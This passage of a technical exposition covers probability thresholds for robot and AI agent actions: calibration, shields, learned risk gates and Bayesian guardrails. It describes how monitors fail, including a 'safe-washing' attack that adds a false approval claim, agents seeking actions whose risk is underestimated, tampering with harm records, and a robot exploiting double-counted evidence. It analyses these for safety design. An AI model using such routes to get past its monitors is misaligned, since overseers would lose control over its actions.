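| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.99989 | 0.99981 |
| 100 | above 0.99999 | 0.99989 | 0.984 |

In the last column, confidence peaks at five readings and then falls, because a long series without false alarms suggests that the sensor is jammed. At θ = 0.99, the robot is no longer permitted to act once it gets its ninetieth clear reading in a row.

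Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the same effect for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. Drawing on earlier experiments, they took it that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They then assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, so that every witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start even, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses and then declines as more witnesses agree, so it never reaches 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues suspect that real bias rates are higher than the ones they assumed. They also apply the analysis to randomised tests for prime numbers, where repeating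 the test is supposed to make an error as unlikely as the user wishes. Once they allow for rare hardware faults, they find that some published analyses understate the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

In general, two prior probabilities limit how confident the agent can become: the probability that the action is safe, and the probability that it is unsafe but a shared fault makes it look safe. If the robot's model includes the fault, a θ above that limit stops the robot for good. If it doesn't, the robot computes 0.99999 after four clear readings and opens the door, although the correct probability is 0.99988. Someone who sets θ at 0.9999 for this door is therefore claiming that such faults affect fewer than nine occupied rooms in ten thousand. If nobody can support that claim, the company should lower θ or find another kind of evidence.

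### Waiting for more evidence

A robot that takes a fixed number of readings wastes some of them on clear cases and stops too early on doubtful ones. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential test, which sets two limits on the evidence and continues until it crosses one of them. For the door, the upper limit is the threshold itself, odds of 99. The designer chooses the lower limit, at which the robot gives up. If it gives up once the probability of an empty room is 0.1 or less, it compares with the fixed designs as follows:

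| Readings taken | Average number | Acting rate at θ = 0.99 | Unsafe openings per million rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| always two | 2 | 0.813 | 1,000 |
| always four | 4 | 0.888 | 370 |
| always six | 6 | 0.898 | 127 |
| until one limit is crossed | 2.2 | 0.899 | 1,220 |

The sequential robot acts as often as the one with six readings and uses little more than a third of the evidence. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average, whether the room is empty or occupied. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that the robot opens as soon as it reaches the threshold, so it is no more confident than the threshold requires.

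The threshold limits how often a robot opens an occupied room, even if the robot can keep taking readings until it gets the result it needs. To go from odds of 9 to odds of 99 that a room is empty, the robot needs a record of readings at least 11 times as likely in an empty room as in an occupied one. Adding up all such records shows that, even with unlimited readings, the robot has at most a 1 in 11 chance of opening an occupied room. With this sensor, the chance is about 1 in 80.

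Each reading also takes time, so the robot should take one only if it expects to gain more time than the reading uses. Suppose again that a safe opening saves one minute and an unsafe one loses 99. After two clear readings, opening at once gains 0.877 minutes on average. Taking a third reading and opening only if it is clear gains 0.937 minutes, so the third reading is worthwhile if it takes less than about 3.6 seconds. A fourth reading after three clear ones is worth nothing by itself, because an alarm would leave the probability of safety at 0.9977 and the robot would open anyway. A threshold derived from the stakes is the lowest confidence at which opening is better than walking away, but the robot may do better still by taking more readings until its confidence is somewhat higher.

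### Other ways to regain permission

**Acting to learn.** A robot can act mainly to get information. Suppose it knocks, and somebody in the room answers nine times in ten. Silence then multiplies the odds of an empty room by 10. One clear reading and a silence give 0.9988, the same confidence as two clear readings, but the acting rate is 0.856 instead of 0.813 because an empty room never answers. The knock also helps when the sensor may be pointing at the wrong room, since somebody behind the door can answer wherever the sensor points. Three clear readings and a silence take the odds to about 41,600, well past the cap of 9,999 for sensor readings alone. Adding evidence that fails for a different reason raises this cap. However, knocking disturbs anyone in the room, and somebody who is asleep will not answer a second knock either.

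In a dense crowd, people hide the landmarks a robot uses to locate itself. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) argues that the robot has to take this into account when choosing both where to move and where to point its camera.

**Better sensors.** If the sensor reported "clear" for an occupied room 1% of the time instead of 10%, one clear reading would be enough for the robot to act, since it would raise the probability that the room is empty to 0.9988. The acting rate would be 0.856. If instead the sensor gave false alarms 1% of the time rather than 5%, the robot would still need two clear readings, but its acting rate would be 0.883. The first improvement saves time, while the second lets the robot into more of the empty rooms.

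**Smaller or reversible actions.** A less harmful action has a lower threshold, as with the door that opened slowly. Suppose the robot can push the door open by a hand's width, look in, and close it again. If nudging somebody is nine times as bad as a successful look is good, θ for the push is 0.9, and the robot may push before taking any reading. If its camera then overlooks a person once in a thousand times and never mistakes an empty room for an occupied one, an empty view raises the probability to 0.99989, and the robot may open the door fully. However, one push in ten nudges somebody, and closing the door does not undo the harm if that person was holding a hot drink. The requirement should also limit how far the door may move under the lower threshold. Otherwise a supplier could describe a full opening as fifty small pushes and test each one against the lower threshold.

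The robot can hand a task over to a porter, just as the character reader left rejected characters to a clerk. Simeone notes that a designer can give each handover a fixed penalty or credit the robot with the result of what the human then does. Once the calculation includes the porter's time, "do nothing" no longer looks free, and a company can see how much its caution costs.

### The freezing robot

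The best-documented cases of over-caution involve robots that move among people. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction would not prevent a planner from running out of free paths in a dense enough crowd. Each additional person takes up part of a fixed floor, so the best remaining path gets worse until none is left. Uncertainty can only add to the occupied space. The further ahead the planner looks, the larger the area in which each person might be, until these areas cover the whole floor.

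On this account, the planner's mistake is to assume that people's paths do not depend on the robot. People in crowds make room for one another. A planner that leaves this out calculates the probability that a gap will be there if nobody reacts, instead of the probability that the move would be safe if the robot made it. These two probabilities also differ for the person in the doorway, who steps aside only when the door begins to move.

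Trautman's planner therefore treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It samples possible paths for every member, including the robot, and gives little weight to combinations in which any two members come close together. The robot then follows its own path from the most probable combination and plans again about ten times a second. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everybody will give way, because it would make the robot aggressive. In his model, evidence that a particular person is not yielding outweighs the expectation that people cooperate.

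He first tested the planner on video of a crowded university entrance, giving it the start and goal of each of ten people who had walked through the crowd. In his table, these people travelled 378 pixels on average, the cooperative planner 370, and a planner that expected no cooperation 403, usually because it went around the crowd. The recorded crowd could not react to a simulated robot, so the test shows only that the planner anticipated gaps the crowd had opened for a real person.

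In the main experiment, a robot crossed six metres of a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime in 488 runs. One of the planners applied a probability threshold almost exactly as this rule describes. It predicted everyone's movement half a second ahead, rejected any speed with a collision probability above 0.3, and chose the fastest remaining speed, or zero if none remained. This required only a 0.7 probability of safety, yet at densities above 0.55 people per square metre the robot made essentially no progress and waited until the crowd thinned.

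Caution did not make the robot safe either. A planner that predicted individual people well but expected no cooperation tended to avoid the crowd by creeping along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise. A human monitor had to stop it in 63 per cent of 126 runs, against 19 per cent of 108 runs for the full cooperative planner. A simpler cooperative planner with cruder predictions had to be stopped in 28 per cent of 89 runs, which suggests that modelling cooperation mattered more than predicting individuals well. The monitor was Trautman, who judged when a collision was imminent and knew what he was testing, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. People who steered the robot by remote control never needed stopping in 85 runs, but they found crowd densities above 0.8 extremely difficult, and all the autonomous planners consistently failed at those densities.

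A robot can also be over-cautious without stopping. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and describes a self-driving car creeping across a junction as a milder form of the same problem.

### Measuring caution and safety together

Later studies report failures to act as well as safety failures. *TASC* (2026) describes the share of episodes that run out of time as the standard proxy for freezing. It simulates 10,000 environments and counts only the first episode in each, because counting every episode would overrepresent short ones and underrepresent the long ones in which robots freeze.

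*HiCrowd* (2026) shows why both numbers are necessary. Its robot learns to pick and follow a group of people going its way. The comparison used 500 test episodes built from recordings of real pedestrians, and a robot failed if it took three times as long as a straight walk to the goal. In one setting the simulated people reacted to the robot, and in the other they replayed their recorded movements.

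| Planner | Collisions, people react | Timeouts, people react | Collisions, people don't react | Timeouts, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd, which follows a group | 0 | 0 | 12 per cent | 0 |
| MPC, which plans a few steps ahead towards the goal | 0 | 2 per cent | 9 per cent | 15 per cent |
| ORCA, which assumes that everybody shares the avoiding | 0 | 23 per cent | 26 per cent | 13 per cent |
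| SARL, a learned policy | 0 | 22 per cent | 71 per cent | 5 per cent |

When people reacted, a requirement on collisions alone could not distinguish the four planners, although two of them failed to arrive in more than a fifth of episodes. When people didn't react, MPC had fewer collisions than HiCrowd but often failed to arrive. A minimum acting rate should count tasks finished on time, since a robot can keep moving without reaching its goal by the deadline. With people who reacted, ORCA stood still in only 1.3 per cent of time steps but missed the deadline in 23 per cent of episodes.

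Other methods try to keep the robot out of situations where no move is safe. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians are about to close in and steers the robot away from that zone. It is designed for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper says that beyond a certain density a robot can hardly avoid freezing unless people cooperate. *L2B* (2020) has the robot address pedestrians to clear a path, and *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes an earlier system that used speech, arm movements and light touch for the same purpose. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) finds that planners trained by trial and error often freeze too, and lists changes to their training rewards among the remedies.

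Safety and progress still conflict in the densest crowds. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a robot among 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in an arena three metres square and tested it with up to 21. The robot reached its goal in more than 99 per cent of episodes, but reached it without a collision in only 86 per cent. Geometric planners such as ORCA stayed safe in the same arena but often froze, because there is frequently no collision-free velocity at such densities.

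When no action satisfies both requirements, a robot has to break one of them, and its designer has usually decided which. The factory robot in *EvoPlan* (2026) tries to stay 1.2 metres from everybody, but in simulations with more than about one person per 60 square metres, its planner often found no such path and passed closer to keep moving. Trautman's threshold planner gave up progress instead. The writer of a requirement should state this choice explicitly, for instance that the threshold always takes precedence and that the robot must call for help after a minute without a permitted move.

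## Enforcing a threshold when the probabilities are learned

In the examples so far, the robot's probability came from a model with known error rates, which many agents do not have. A neural network may instead estimate from a camera image that a room is empty with probability 0.99, and the robot, or a separate monitor that can block its actions, compares that estimate with θ. An inspector cannot recompute the correct probability from the log, so the inspector has to find out how often rooms with an estimate of 0.99 turn out to be empty.

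### Calibration

An estimator is calibrated if, for every probability q it returns, the fact whose probability it estimates holds in a fraction q of the cases where it returns q. For example, if a calibrated estimator returns a 0.99 probability of being empty for each of 1,000 rooms, about 990 of them are empty.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Simeone gives the example of an estimator that ignores the observation and always returns the overall frequency. In the offices, it would return 0.9 for every room and be perfectly calibrated. A robot that relied on it would never open a door at θ = 0.99, and would open every door at θ = 0.9, even after a long series of alarms.

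If the estimator is calibrated and the robot opens exactly when the estimate is at least θ, its success rate is also at least θ. This follows from the averaging argument of Zamir and Moses, applied to an agent whose local state contains only the estimate. The per-action requirement holds only relative to that local state. If the log contains something that the network ignores, such as an alarm a minute earlier, a particular opening may be much riskier than the estimate indicates.

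### How a threshold selects overestimates

An estimator can be right on average and still break the threshold. Suppose a robot visits 10,000 rooms. For half of them the correct probability of an empty room is 0.97, and for the other half it is 0.99. The estimator is exact for the second half. For the first half it is off by 0.02, too high as often as too low. At θ = 0.99 the result is:

| Rooms | Correct probability | Estimate | Does the robot open? | Unsafe openings |
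|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.97 | 0.95 | no | 0 |
| 2,500 | 0.97 | 0.99 | yes | 75 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | yes | 50 |

The robot opens 7,500 doors, and 125 of those rooms are occupied. Its success rate is 0.983, although every estimate it acted on was 0.99. The estimation errors cancel over all 10,000 rooms, but the threshold filters out the underestimates and lets the overestimates through.

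Repeated attempts make this worse. If the estimator takes a new picture each time and its errors are independent, a robot allowed ten tries will get an estimate of 0.99 at almost every door. It then opens nearly all 10,000 doors, about 200 of them unsafely. A capable agent that searches through many possible actions can have the same effect even if it checks each action only once, because it may settle on actions whose risk the monitor underestimates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the unsolved problems of such monitors.

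Expected calibration error, the usual summary of miscalibration, can be small even when an agent violates its threshold. It groups cases by estimate and averages the gap between each group's estimate and its success rate, weighted by group size. In the table, the gaps are 0.02 for a quarter of the rooms and 0.0067 for the rest, which averages to 0.01, yet the robot makes two thirds more unsafe openings than θ allows. Simeone also notes that the measure depends on the arbitrary width of the groups. The relevant figure for a threshold rule is the success rate among cases with an estimate of at least θ.

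Methods such as Platt scaling adjust an estimator after training so that its estimates match the frequencies in a separate set of cases. In the example, a perfect adjustment would turn 0.99 into 0.983 and 0.95 into 0.97. No estimate would then reach θ, so the robot would open no doors, whereas with the correct probabilities it could open 5,000. The adjustment removes the false confidence, but distinguishing the two kinds of room requires a better estimator.

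Testing high thresholds takes many cases. If 299 rooms in a row with estimates of at least θ all prove empty, an inspector can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of such rooms are empty. For 99.9 per cent the inspector needs 2,995 rooms, and for 99.999 per cent about 300,000. Safety margins that don't rely on assumptions about the data can require more cases. With two possible states and 95 per cent confidence, Simeone's formula for how far an observed frequency may lie from the true one gives a margin of √(2.19/n) after n cases. An observed frequency of 0.995 therefore supports a θ of 0.99 only after about 87,600 cases. Both tests apply only to places like those where the cases came from, since the success rate depends on the prior.

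### Shields

A shield blocks any action an agent proposes outside a permitted set, and it can do so while the agent is still learning by trial and error. Jansen and colleagues (2020) proposed probabilistic shields, which use a probabilistic criterion to decide what to block. These shields work in Markov decision processes, where the agent sees the full state. Bengio and colleagues contrast them with their own method, which does not need the true model.

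When the agent sees only part of the state, one family of shields uses no probabilities. The shield in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) tracks only the set of states that the agent might be in. After each action and observation, it updates this set to the states that are reachable from the old one and could have produced the observation. It permits an action only if the agent can still avoid the unsafe states with certainty afterwards, whichever of the possible states it is in.

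This extends the strict rule to everything that may follow the action, so the shield would never let the robot open its door. Carr and colleagues use a grid in which a move normally takes the agent one cell, but with probability 0.1 the agent slips and moves two. An agent two cells from a trap may not step towards it, however rare slips are.

In return, the shield needs no probabilities, only a list of which transitions and observations are possible. The guarantee still holds if a designer estimates the slip rate at 0.1 and it is really 0.3, but not if the list omits a possible transition. The shield also accounts for later steps, so it never lets the agent into a position from which every action is too dangerous.

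A grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ sets of cells, too many to go through. Carr and colleagues therefore divide the model into parts and compute a shield for each. Each part includes the states just across its border, which the local model treats as places the agent cannot leave, so the local shield accounts for where an exit leads. When the agent crosses into another part, the method passes along information about its possible states. A quadrant of 16 cells has only 65,535 sets, not counting those that include border cells.

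In experiments, the divided shield kept a learning agent safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than competing model-based methods could handle. Shielded agents also earned higher rewards than unshielded ones and needed fewer training episodes, especially when rewards were rare. Dividing the shield thus makes it easier to enforce safety with certainty. A threshold θ below 1 would again require the probabilities, and finding a policy that meets such a threshold is undecidable.

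### Learned gates

A learned gate estimates the risk of each possible action directly from recent data, without first computing a probability for every hidden state. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* and tested it mainly on insulin dosing for simulated patients. The controller receives a glucose reading every three minutes but no information about meals, and insulin acts with a delay.

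The controller summarises a fixed number of recent readings and doses. A trained predictor uses this summary to estimate, for each possible dose, the risk of a safety violation in the near future. The gate admits a dose only if this risk is at most a limit R_max, so θ is 1 − R_max. The controller then picks the admitted dose with the best score. Each dose has several separately trained estimates of its long-term value, and its score moves from the highest estimate towards the lowest as the predicted risk rises. If the highest is 10 and the lowest is 4, a dose with a risk of 0.1 scores 9.4 and one with a risk of 0.5 scores 7.

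If no dose passes, the controller takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, whereas under the threshold rule the agent would not act. For example, if R_max is 0.05 and the lowest predicted risk is 0.3, the controller still gives that dose. There may be no harmless alternative for a patient, because giving no insulin also has risks. A requirement for such a controller should specify which action counts as "not acting" and whether that action must meet θ.

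Liu and colleagues trained the controller for a month of simulated time and tested it for the next 14 days on 10 virtual patients. Adults spent 82.0 per cent of the time in the target range and adolescents 71.6 per cent. For adults this was 4.7 per cent better than PPO, a standard learning method, and 7.6 per cent better than a planner that maintains explicit beliefs about the hidden state. For adolescents the gains were 5.9 and 14.7 per cent. The gate took 4.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 61.9 for the planner.

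The gate had the best average rank over three measures: time with blood sugar in range, too low and too high. But two other learned controllers kept adults out of low blood sugar for more of the time, and the planner did the same for adolescents, though all three allowed more high blood sugar. The average rank hides this trade-off because it counts low and high readings equally, and a threshold on the risk of low blood sugar might well favour the more cautious controllers. On two navigation tasks from Safety-Gym, a simulated benchmark, the gate balanced reward and safety cost better than several standard methods for safe learning.

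The theory behind the gate bounds the difference between its value estimates and those of an ideal safe controller. The bound divides the error in the risk estimates by 1 − β and the loss from using only recent history by (1 − β)², where β is the discount factor, which sets how much the future counts. At β = 0.99, this multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10,000. The bound covers errors in value for an idealised version of the gate. It does not show that an admitted dose is safe with probability θ.

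*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee with another gate, for AI agents that call other software. If a program can determine exactly whether an action would break a rule, the gate uses that program. Otherwise, a learned judge gives the action a risk score, and if the score reaches a cut-off, the gate blocks the action and the agent does nothing instead. Setting the cut-off from past cases with known outcomes keeps the expected unsafe loss over a whole episode below a chosen δ.

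This guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones so closely that their order carries no information. An attack on the agent breaks that assumption. The paper demonstrates a "safe-washing" attack, which adds a claim that somebody has approved the action, and concludes that calibration alone does not make a gate secure.

A cut-off can limit the probability that an unsafe action is admitted without limiting the probability that an admitted action is unsafe. One common way to set it is to collect 999 actions known to be unsafe, score them, and place the cut-off at the tenth-lowest score. A new unsafe action from the same source is then admitted with probability at most 0.01. As with the sensor's error rate, a base rate is also needed to work out the probability that an admitted action is safe. If the gate admits 1 per cent of unsafe actions and 90 per cent of safe ones, about 1.1 per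 cent of admitted actions are unsafe when half of all proposed actions are, but only about one in 90,000 when one proposed action in a thousand is.

### Bayesian guardrails

A Bayesian guardrail keeps several theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Each theory gives its own probability that an action will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' answers can go wrong if the right member is in the minority, while always using the highest probability of harm is safe but may forbid every action. Their guardrail therefore uses the highest probability given by any theory that is still plausible, and rejects the action if it exceeds a limit C. The threshold θ is 1 − C.

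The guardrail ranks theories by their current probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories and makes the guardrail stricter.

The bound holds even when data arrive in any order and depend on earlier actions. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest among the plausible theories at every time and for every action. The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability, which on average never rises as data come in. The chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Otherwise, the true theory's posterior probability stays above δ times its prior, and hence above α, so the theory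 remains plausible.

Suppose the robot at the door is in the offices described earlier with probability 0.8 and in the hospital, where nine rooms in ten are occupied, with probability 0.2. At its first door it gets two clear readings, which are about eight times as likely in the offices as in the hospital, so the probability that it is in the hospital falls to 0.030. The risk that the room is occupied is then 0.0012 under the office theory and 0.091 under the hospital theory.

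A guardrail that averages the two theories calculates a risk of 0.0039 and lets the robot open the door at θ = 0.99. For the bound to hold with δ = 0.05 even if the hospital theory is true, α must be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With α = 0.009, the hospital theory stays on the list and the highest risk is 0.091, so the robot may not open the door. If the robot also gets two clear readings at the next door, the probability of the hospital theory falls to 0.0037, so the theory drops off the list and the robot may open the door.

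Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent data from a fixed source. They multiply each theory's current probability by its probability of harm and take the theory with the largest product. Once there is enough data, that theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. The result does not specify how much data is enough, and it assumes that no two theories make identical predictions.

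Both results require that the true theory be on the list with a prior above zero and that the probabilities be calculated exactly. The δ is an allowance on top of C. With C = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, there is up to a one in twenty chance that the true theory drops off the list at some point and the bound then fails.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten levers. The average payoff of each lever depends on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 equally likely ones, and any single payoff above a limit causes an explosion that ends the game. The best levers are thus also the most dangerous. Each game lasted at most 25 rounds, and ended early if the guardrail rejected every lever. Over 10,000 games they compared their guardrails with one that averages over the patterns and one that cheats by using the true pattern:

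- The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions at a strict C but many at C = 0.1. A risk of 0.1 in each of 25 rounds adds up to a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.
- The averaging guardrail had no explosions at a strict C. At looser limits it often let the agent die, and it generally earned less than the cheating one.
- The plausible-list guardrail depended heavily on α. Near 1 it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent, while near 0 it rejected almost everything. In between it performed about as well as averaging.

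With 1,024 equally likely patterns, the guarantee at δ = 0.05 needs an α below 0.00005, and the agent hardly acts when α is that small. In a further test with a large α, the guardrail overestimated harm across all levers more often than the bound guarantees, but it usually underestimated harm for levers with a true risk of 0.5. The overestimates were mostly for harmless levers, where caution doesn't prevent any harm.

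The plausible list does help when the data can't distinguish harm from recorded harm. A theory of "harm" and a theory of "recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the recording works. If α is small, both theories stay on the list with high probability. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided the theory of "harm" counts tampering as a harm.

Later work keeps the threshold but gets the probability from a different source. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail built on "Scientist AI", a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals. The guardrail raises a warning, which can block the action, if the probability of harm passes a threshold or if harm is plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety goals. It can also refuse questions with extremely unlikely premises, because probabilities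 conditional on such premises are unreliable or undefined.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the predictor in this design. The paper's guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than α compared with abstaining. This relative limit suits situations in which doing nothing is also dangerous, but an α that allows the risk to rise from 0.001 to 0.01 also allows it to rise from 0.1 to 0.53. Anyone who wants an absolute limit θ on the risk has to add it separately.

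According to the 2026 argument, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. The argument assumes that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, and that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions. It does not cover uncoordinated errors from too little data or computing power, which are enough to produce the 125 unsafe openings in the table.

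### Reward machines with uncertain detectors

The mechanisms above apply the threshold to the risk of an action. Some systems apply one much earlier, to the detections they use to work out what has happened. A reward machine is a small automaton used to train an agent. It changes state when events occur, such as "collected the package" or "ran a red light", and gives rewards or penalties as it does so. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied what happens when the detectors of these events are unreliable.

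The simplest method treats an event as having happened if its probability is at least 0.5. In one test, a robot had to dig up gold and bring it to a depot. It gave a 0.6 probability to a nearby cell holding gold, but the cell held worthless pyrite. After the robot dug there, the automaton recorded that it had gold, and the robot learned to go straight to the depot. In another test, a car had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the traffic light when it entered a crossing backwards. It learned to run red lights in reverse, because the method couldn't record that it might have run one.

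A threshold protects people only if it applies to the safe claim. Suppose the car ran a red light with probability 0.4. A cut-off of 0.5 on "ran a red light" discards this possibility, and raising the cut-off to 0.99 still discards it. The safe claim, "did not run a red light", has probability 0.6, so it fails at θ = 0.99.

A second method keeps the probabilities instead of cutting them off and updates a probability for each state of the automaton, but it also fails because it treats every detection as independent. If the robot digs in a cell that holds gold with probability 0.3, the method's probability of having found gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which passes 0.99 after 13 digs. The correct probability remains 0.3, because every dig in that cell gives the same result. The method counts the same evidence again with each dig, and the robot learned to exploit this by digging repeatedly in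 the same place.

Li and colleagues address this by estimating the automaton's state directly from the whole history, so that the estimator can learn which detections depend on one another. In all four test environments, agents trained this way did about as well as agents that saw the true events, while agents that ignored the structure of the task made little progress. The method needs training data labelled with the true states, and Li and colleagues warn that such data may contain too few examples of rare events.

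Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, also learn the automaton from unreliable detections. In their example, a sensor for coffee machines is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not a machine is there. Only two of the 108 cells in the grid have a machine, so when the sensor fires, the probability that one is there is just 0.65. Their agent keeps this as a 0.65 probability that the first part of the task is done. It did about as well as agents with hand-made automata and better than recurrent neural networks, which have to learn the structure of the task for themselves.

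Their update still takes the probability of each event from the current detection alone. If the agent stays in the same cell and the sensor fires again, the probability rises to 0.88. If an object that fools the sensor once always fools it again, the correct value is still 0.65, so 0.88 is too high. If the sensor's errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives 0.995, so 0.88 is too low. An agent that needs 0.99 before acting would therefore wrongly hold back when the errors are independent. When the errors repeat, each further detection would bring it closer to acting too soon.

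### What happens when the estimate is wrong

| Mechanism | Where θ enters | What it relies on | Effect of a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield that tracks possible states | fixed at 1 | a complete list of possible transitions and observations | none from wrong probabilities, but a missing transition can lead to harm |
| Learned gate | as a limit on each action's predicted risk | future cases that resemble the training or test cases | underestimated risks pass, and the limit selects them |
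| Bayesian guardrail | as a limit on the worst risk among plausible theories | the true theory on the list, with exact probabilities | a more cautious theory can compensate, as long as it stays on the list |
| Reward machine with a cut-off | as 0.5 on each detection | correct detections | the automaton may stay in the wrong state for the rest of the task |

If an estimate overstates an action's risk and the agent's fallback is not to act, the only loss is that the agent acts less often, provided that not acting is harmless. Shields and strict Bayesian guardrails mostly err in this direction. Learned gates have no such tendency, and a cut-off on detections can understate the risk whenever the event it discards is the harm itself.

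Among the four, the shield is the natural choice for a harm that the agent can rule out completely, such as driving off a known ledge. A Bayesian guardrail suits cases with a short list of credible theories, like the office and the hospital. Where only a learned estimate is available, the requirement should rest on tests of that estimate, for instance:

"The robot may open a door only if the monitor's first estimate for that visit is at least 0.99. If the monitor returns no estimate, the door stays shut. Before the robot enters service in a building, and after every change to the monitor, staff check 299 rooms there that received an estimate of at least 0.99. All 299 must be empty."

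The word "first" rules out repeated attempts, and testing in the building itself guards against the base rate being different there. If staff find one occupied room, they can extend the test to 473 rooms, but only if the plan allowed for the extension from the start and used a stricter standard at each stage. Otherwise, by choosing whether to continue, they would again be selecting favourable results.
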